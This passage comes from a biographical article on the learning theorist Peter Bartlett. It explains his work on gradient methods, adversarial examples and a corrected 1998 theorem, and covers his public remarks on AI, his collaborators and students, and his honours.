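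They also compared the trained model with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. When the grower's list is about as long as the training lists, the model's error nearly matches that of ridge regression with the best possible penalty, which no other method beats on average on these tasks. When the lengths are very different, the model can do worse. Judging by the one-reading example, this is because a correction that suits lists of 20 is too strong for lists of 2,000.

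### Larger steps

Gradient flow is also an idealisation, since real training takes steps of finite size, often large ones. Bartlett's recent papers concentrate on these finite steps. The CSAuthors publication list *Peter L. Bartlett* has ten entries for 2025. Five have gradient descent in the title, and none mentions transformers or in-context learning.

In practice, training often works better with steps large enough to make the loss oscillate than with small ones, although the traditional advice is to keep steps small enough for the loss to fall every time. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, a step size above 2/c overshoots the bottom by more at each step, and training diverges. But logistic loss flattens out as examples move further onto the correct side of the boundary, so a step size that is too large at first can become stable later. According to the abstract in Meister's notice,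 Bartlett's Sydney lecture of December 2025 was about the benefits of this early oscillation, for linear rules and for networks with several layers.

### Deliberate attacks and human preferences

Someone can also change the data deliberately. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. This can happen even when overfitting is benign. In the earlier peach example, the rule memorised a mistake by spreading it over 100 readings, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 0.1 in each reading of a new peach mostly cancel, and shift the prediction by about 0.01. If an adversary matches the sign of each change to the sign of the weight, the changes add up and shift the prediction by 0.1. With 10,000 readings and weights a hundredth of the size, the adversary's changes have 100 times the effect of random ones.

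Bartlett has worked on the theory of such attacks since at least 2019, when he co-wrote *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of rules can match coin tosses, so the subject is close to his early work on how much data learning requires. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) is about networks with random weights, which separates the effect of a network's structure from that of its training. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) is about the tension between generalisation and robustness.

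He also co-wrote *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020). Preference learning uses comparisons, such as which of two peaches a customer would rather buy, and developers use similar comparisons to train chatbots. Having several criteria complicates the problem, because one peach may taste better while the other is cheaper. These papers are mathematical, and their subjects are not evidence of what Bartlett thinks about AI policy.

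### Public statements

His public remarks on AI are few and mostly about theory. In August 2020, when he and his colleagues won the grant for their collaboration on deep learning, he credited the field's recent success to "a spirit of craftsmanship". He added that much of the work contradicted classical statistics, and that there were "many things we don't understand about how and why these systems work". Bin Yu, not Bartlett, warned in the same announcement, which BigDATAwire reprinted, that deep learning could cause harm if people use it improperly, especially in health and medicine.

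When he took up the Google post in July 2022, he said the hub planned varied research in AI and machine learning, and hoped it would lead to better systems "that we can rely on", according to iTnews. He did not say what would make a system reliable or how anyone would check. The quotation was given to the press for the launch of a corporate laboratory, so it shows only that reliability was one of the hub's stated aims.

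In November 2024 he gave a free public lecture at Berkeley. The abstract, in Bay Area Science's *The Science of Modern Machine Learning* (2024), describes two surprises. Simple gradient methods find excellent solutions to problems where they could easily get stuck, and the resulting models predict well without any explicit effort to limit their complexity. UC San Diego's *Modern machine learning methods*, an abstract for another of his lectures, describes the same surprises in almost the same words. In both, he presents the gap in understanding as an opportunity for theory but doesn't discuss whether people should rely on the systems in the meantime.

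His Sydney lecture was part of a programme on AI safety. The organisers argue in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* that limited understanding of neural networks makes it hard to assess the risks of adopting AI rapidly. Another speaker, Vanessa Kosoy, called unaligned superintelligence the greatest danger facing civilisation. Bartlett's abstract does not mention safety or risk, and speaking in the programme does not mean he shares the views of its organisers or other speakers.

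He does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk from AI, on regulation or on the open letters that other researchers have signed, and neither this nor his job at Google is evidence of his views. His name is common enough that a signatory listed as "Peter Bartlett" with no affiliation could be someone else.

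## Who has he worked with and taught, and what honours has he received?

Bartlett has written at least 243 papers, according to CSAuthors' *Peter L. Bartlett*. The bibliography dblp, on its own page titled *Peter L. Bartlett*, lists no paper that he wrote alone after 2010.

His longest collaboration is probably with Philip Long, who also worked on the benign overfitting paper. When they published *More Theorems About Scale-Sensitive Dimensions and Learning* (1995), Bartlett was in Canberra and Long was at Duke University. Long had moved to the National University of Singapore by 1997, and both men worked at Google by 2023, when they published a correction to a 1998 paper.

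### The 1998 paper and its correction

In *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, Bartlett and Long asked how accurately a learner can predict a number instead of a class. Suppose the grower rescales sugar content to run from 0 to 1. She measures m − 1 peaches exactly and then predicts the sugar content of one more. She knows that the true relationship between a peach and its sugar belongs to some class of rules, but not which rule it is. The theorem promised that, for any gap γ, some method has an average error of at most

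2d/m + γ,

whatever the true rule and the mix of fruit. Here d is the size of the largest set of peaches that the class can split in every possible way, with each peach's sugar content at least γ above or below one shared threshold. The fat-shattering dimension differs only in allowing each peach its own threshold.

The method was a series of yes-or-no questions. Is the sugar content above 1/2? If so, is it above 3/4? If not, is it above 1/4? Each answer halves the remaining range. A separate prediction rule answers each question, and its chance of a serious mistake is at most d/m. (A wrong answer is not serious if the true value lies within γ of the threshold.)

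That limit holds only for a threshold chosen before anyone picks the peaches. The first threshold is always 1/2, but the second is 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the first answer, and therefore on the peach itself. Ishaq Aden-Ali, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Abhishek Shetty and Nikita Zhivotovskiy noticed that the proof had ignored this dependence. Cherapanamjeri was Bartlett's doctoral student at the time.

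Suppose d/m is 0.01. The rules for 1/4 and 3/4 may each be wrong on a different 1 per cent of peaches, and the first answer may send exactly those peaches to the rule that fails on them. The second answer could then be wrong 2 per cent of the time. The third step has four possible thresholds, so its limit is 4 per cent. A mistake adds half as much error at each later step, and in the original proof these shrinking errors added up to 2d/m. If the chance of a mistake can double at each step, the errors stop shrinking and their sum grows with the number of questions.

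Bartlett and Long repaired the theorem with a similar method that asks all its questions at once. It uses a fixed grid of thresholds, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and counts the yes answers. A peach with a sugar content of 0.62 should get 62 of them. Each wrong answer moves the prediction by only 0.01, and no threshold depends on the peach, so the limit on serious mistakes applies to every question. On average, these mistakes move the prediction by at most d/m. Wrong answers close to the true value add at most about γ, and a finer grid makes the rounding error as small as one likes. The new bound is

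d/m + γ.

When d is 10, m is 1,000 and γ is 0.05, the guaranteed error is 0.06, compared with 0.07 under the original theorem. Because the new theorem is stronger, results that relied only on the old statement still hold. The *Journal of Computer and System Sciences* published the correction in March 2024. It was at least the third correction to one of Bartlett's papers, as dblp lists others from 2008 and 2010.

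The 1998 paper also dealt with a harder problem, in which the grower does not assume that any rule in her class is exactly right and only wants to come within some ε of the best one. Earlier work gave an upper bound on the number of peaches she needs, based on the fat-shattering dimension at a gap of ε/192. Bartlett and Long's bound uses the dimension at ε/5. For an ε of 0.1, that is a gap of 0.02 instead of about 0.0005. Some classes have a finite dimension only at the wider gap, so the new bound covers more classes.

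They also asked at what gap the dimension must be finite for her to succeed given enough peaches. They weakened the known condition until the gap they showed to be sufficient and the gap they showed to be necessary differed only by a factor of two. Long removed that factor for learning in 2001. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) settled the matching question for uniform convergence, which requires every rule in the class to have a sample average close to its true average at the same time.

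dblp lists no joint papers by Bartlett and Long between 1998 and 2018. They resumed in 2018 with work on deep networks in which each layer initially passes its input through unchanged. Several papers on gradient descent followed. They also worked with Olivier Bousquet on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

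### Colleagues in Canberra and Berkeley

In Canberra, Bartlett also worked with Jonathan Baxter on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Their two papers of 2001, one with Lex Weaver, are about policy gradients. The system estimates from experience how a small change to its parameters would affect its long-run reward, then adjusts the parameters to increase that reward. These estimates are noisy, and in 2004 Bartlett, Baxter and Evan Greensmith published ways to reduce the noise.

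Bartlett began working with Michael Jordan of Berkeley before moving there. In 2002 they and three others published a method for learning a kernel matrix by convex optimisation. A kernel matrix is the table of similarities between examples that a support vector machine uses. Their paper on convex losses came next. Since 2017 most of their joint papers have been about sampling, many of them on Langevin methods, which add random noise to gradient descent so that it draws samples from a probability distribution instead of settling at one point. Statisticians use such samples to show how uncertain an estimate is.

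Bartlett and Martin Wainwright first published together in 2009, with a proof of how much information about a convex function any method needs to minimise it to a given accuracy. They later worked together on reinforcement learning and preference learning.

Bin Yu helped Bartlett lead the deep learning collaboration from 2020, but dblp lists no joint paper by the two between 1998 and 2023. Since then they have written about large step sizes and early stopping, both times with Jingfeng Wu and Matus Telgarsky.

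### Students and postdoctoral researchers

Wee Sun Lee, a co-author of the boosting paper, is the best-documented student from the Australian years. The Chess Programming Wiki lists him as a student of both Bartlett and Robert Williamson, who, like Bartlett, was a student of Tom Downs. It also lists a student of Lee's at the National University of Singapore.

Ambuj Tewari finished his Berkeley PhD under Bartlett in 2007, according to a copy of his home page, *Ambuj Tewari*. They extended the theory of convex losses from two classes to several, as when peaches are sorted into three grades. They also worked on reinforcement learning. Tewari became a professor of statistics at the University of Michigan, according to TTIC's *Research Group*.

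The next group worked mostly on online learning. According to his CV, Rakhlin was a postdoctoral researcher under Bartlett from July 2006 to December 2008, then held posts at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT. He later co-wrote the 2021 review of deep learning. Jacob Abernethy began his PhD in autumn 2006 and finished it with Bartlett in 2011, according to his home page.

In online learning, the learner makes one prediction at a time, sees the answer and adjusts. In 1992 Bartlett assumed a limit on how fast the mix of fruit could change, but much of this later work allows an adversary to choose every peach. No method can then guarantee a low error rate, so the theory instead limits regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If the grower makes 120 mistakes in a season and the best fixed rule would have made 100, her regret is 20.

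Abernethy and Bartlett applied this approach to finance in a 2013 paper with Rafael Frongillo and Andre Wibisono. The Black–Scholes formula for pricing options normally assumes that share prices move at random. The four researchers instead treated the market as an adversary and showed that the formula's price remains the best possible in the worst case. Abernethy taught at Michigan and then at Georgia Tech, and joined Google in 2022, according to Google Research's *Jacob Abernethy*.

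Bartlett and Wainwright jointly supervised Alekh Agarwal. His 2012 thesis was titled *Computational Trade-offs in Statistical Learning*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alekh Agarwal*. In a related paper from 2011, Agarwal and Bartlett studied how to choose between simple and complex models on a limited computing budget. Agarwal now works mainly on reinforcement learning at Google, according to Google Research's *Alekh Agarwal*.

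Bartlett's more recent students have worked on a wider range of subjects. Aldo Pacchiano, whom he supervised with Jordan, studies reinforcement learning and bandit problems, in which a learner sees the result of only the option it chose. If the grower sends each crate to one of three markets, for example, she never learns what the other two would have paid. Pacchiano joined Boston University in 2024 after a postdoctoral position at Microsoft Research and a year at the Broad Institute, according to the university's *Aldo Pacchiano, PhD*.

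Niladri Chatterji finished his PhD under Bartlett in 2021. Their joint papers cover sampling, bandits and benign overfitting. According to his home page, *Niladri S. Chatterji*, he was a postdoc at Stanford and then joined Meta's Llama team, where his main interest is making language models more robust.

Cherapanamjeri, who helped find the flaw in the 1998 proof, was Bartlett's student from 2017 to 2023, according to his CV, *Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri*. His thesis was on robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few extreme or corrupted values cannot ruin. An ordinary average is not robust. If 99 peaches weigh 150 grams each and someone records the hundredth as 15,000 grams, the average almost doubles. He and Bartlett worked on fast ways to estimate an average from data with many extreme values. He then took a postdoctoral post at MIT.

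Spencer Frei, who has written with Bartlett on benign overfitting and in-context learning, became an assistant professor at UC Davis. Frei has since joined Google DeepMind, where Bartlett also works.

### Honours and service

The dates below are from the MIT LIDS biography, and the ACEMS biography gives the same ones. Both leave out the 2011 Laureate Fellowship. A dash means that the biographies give no reason for the honour.

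| Year | Honour | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Malcolm McIntosh Prize for Physical Scientist of the Year | Work in statistical learning theory |
| 2008 | Medallion Lecturer, Institute of Mathematical Statistics | – |
| 2011 | Fellow, Institute of Mathematical Statistics | – |
| 2015 | Fellow, Australian Academy of Science | Analysis of large margin classifiers, learning methods based on convex optimisation, and new techniques for analysing prediction methods |
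| 2018 | Fellow, Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | "For contributions to the theory of machine learning" |

The reason given for the McIntosh Prize comes from a biography by CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, not from the body that awarded the prize. CSAuthors reproduces the ACM's wording.

The Australian Academy of Science was more specific. It mentioned large margin classifiers, which matches his Canberra work on networks and boosting. The methods based on convex optimisation probably include the kernel matrix paper and the work on convex losses. The "new techniques" probably include Rademacher complexity, which he and Shahar Mendelson wrote about in a 2002 paper. The grower can estimate Rademacher complexity from her own peaches, whereas the VC dimension is the same for every orchard.

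The Australian Academy of Science elected him on 25 May 2015 as one of 21 new Fellows, three of them mathematicians or statisticians by the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute's count. The Academy listed him under QUT, although he was also a professor at Berkeley, so he was one of eight new Fellows from Queensland, a record for the state, according to the Academy's *Business leader and top researchers recognised with high science honour* (2015).

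Bartlett has been an associate editor of seven journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Bernoulli*. He has co-chaired the programme committees of the Conference on Computational Learning Theory and of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and co-edited the NeurIPS proceedings for 2011 and 2012. He has also consulted for General Electric, the Australian telephone company Telstra and the hedge fund SAC Capital Advisors.
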